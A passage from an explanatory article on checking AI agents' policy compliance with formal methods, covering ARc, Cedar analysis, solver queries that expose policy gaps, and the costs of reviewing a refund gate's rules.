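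The search starts with the strictest reading and loosens it one step at a time. At each step, a language model judges only the cases that the looser reading adds. The first step would add cases in which the agent pays out more than $500 altogether but no customer gets more than $500. If the model judges that these comply with the policy, the search continues; otherwise it stops. If the starting reading was strict enough, a violation can get through only when the model wrongly approves the added cases. Wrongly rejecting them leaves the gate stricter than necessary.

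Experts examined 20 cases, all about cloud security, and judged the chosen formula safe in every one. Choosing the most common translation instead gave an unsafe formula in 5 of the 20. Asking the same model about each formula as a whole also gave an unsafe formula in 5, and in another 6 the model rejected every candidate. Among 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only those that a language model had flagged, so there may be more. The same model wrote the candidate formulas and judged the steps, so a misreading could pass through every stage.

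### Asking a formula about its gaps

Leaving a policy as prose in the agent's instructions doesn't remove its ambiguities. It only leaves the model to resolve them, perhaps differently in each conversation. People can test such an agent on examples, but they can't ask what it would do in every case. With a formula they can. To check the cancellation rule, a reviewer could ask a solver whether any values satisfy the rule together with

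c is true and h > 24.

The solver returns an example such as h = 25 for the loose rule, which reveals the gap before any customer finds it. It returns "unsat" once the rule is repaired, and that result covers every number of hours above 24.

This works only if someone thinks of the question, so ARc also looks for problems automatically. It reports contradictory rules and variables that no rule uses, and it can generate example situations for a person to judge. It also displays the rules in simple English built from fixed templates, so no language model can introduce a new error at this stage.

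Cedar has similar tools. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes five questions that AWS's analysis can decide:

- whether a set of policies denies every request;
- whether it allows every request;
- whether a second set allows everything that the first one allows;
- whether two sets allow exactly the same requests;
- whether no request is allowed by both sets.

A proof in Lean guarantees the answers are correct for all requests if the solver is correct. The proof covers the translation from Cedar into the solver's formulas, but not the earlier translation from English into Cedar.

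Comparing two versions of a policy can show whether a rewrite changed its meaning. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing site lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this rule into three: owners may view their photos, anyone may view images, and nobody may view private files. The analysis reports that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive. The third rule overrides the first, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. When the exception for private files applies only to the second rule, the analysis confirms that the two versions are equivalent.

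Queries cannot test a distinction that the formulas leave out. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of an album that only the band's members may download. If the program records a user's role as "band member" without recording which band, members of every band get access. The queries use the same variables as the rules, so they cannot reveal the mistake, and a person has to notice it in the list of variables.

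### Review time and solver time

Torlak ran the analysis on eight example applications and found possible mistakes in three. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and all 448 queries for the largest application took seven seconds in total. The people who corrected the airline's refund rules needed several hours, far longer than the solver took on the largest application.

The queries are fast partly because their designers avoid quantifiers. Cedar lets groups contain other groups, and stating the rules for this in full would require a quantifier over all groups. The analysis instead lists the finitely many groups and users that a policy can refer to. ARc uses no quantifiers either. An and colleagues explain that people write policies for other people to read, so the documents contain no complicated quantification. The alternating quantifiers that cause the worst cases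 of Presburger arithmetic therefore rarely come up. ARc's language does allow multiplication of variables, so no algorithm can decide every formula in it.

Reviewing the rules takes longer as the document grows. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. Reading them once, at one minute per rule, would take more than 24 hours, not counting the time needed to consider how they interact. The shop can reuse the reviewed rules, as with the rules people prepared for Soteria. Vatsa and colleagues' program records which sentence each rule came from, so when a policy changes, a reviewer only has to recheck the affected rules.

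Translating each conversation adds time and expense that review can't remove. ARc takes 5 to 15 seconds on average to check an answer, because it calls three language models. Buliani and colleagues estimate that checking 100,000 answers a month costs $13.60, compared with $80,000 for human reviewers. Their estimate leaves out the cost of handling answers that ARc doesn't approve. If all 100,000 were correct and ARc approved 45.5% of them, as it did with the corrected airline rules, reviewing the other 54,500 by hand would cost about $43,600 at the article's rates. A chatbot can revise some of the unapproved answers first. On policies from six companies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

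The refund gate takes the amounts from payment records, so it avoids the ongoing work of translating conversations. The shop still has to decide which $500 limit it wants, when the total resets, and whether a cancelled refund makes the money available again. Each decision changes the formula by a line or two, and the solver can check the new version in a fraction of a second.
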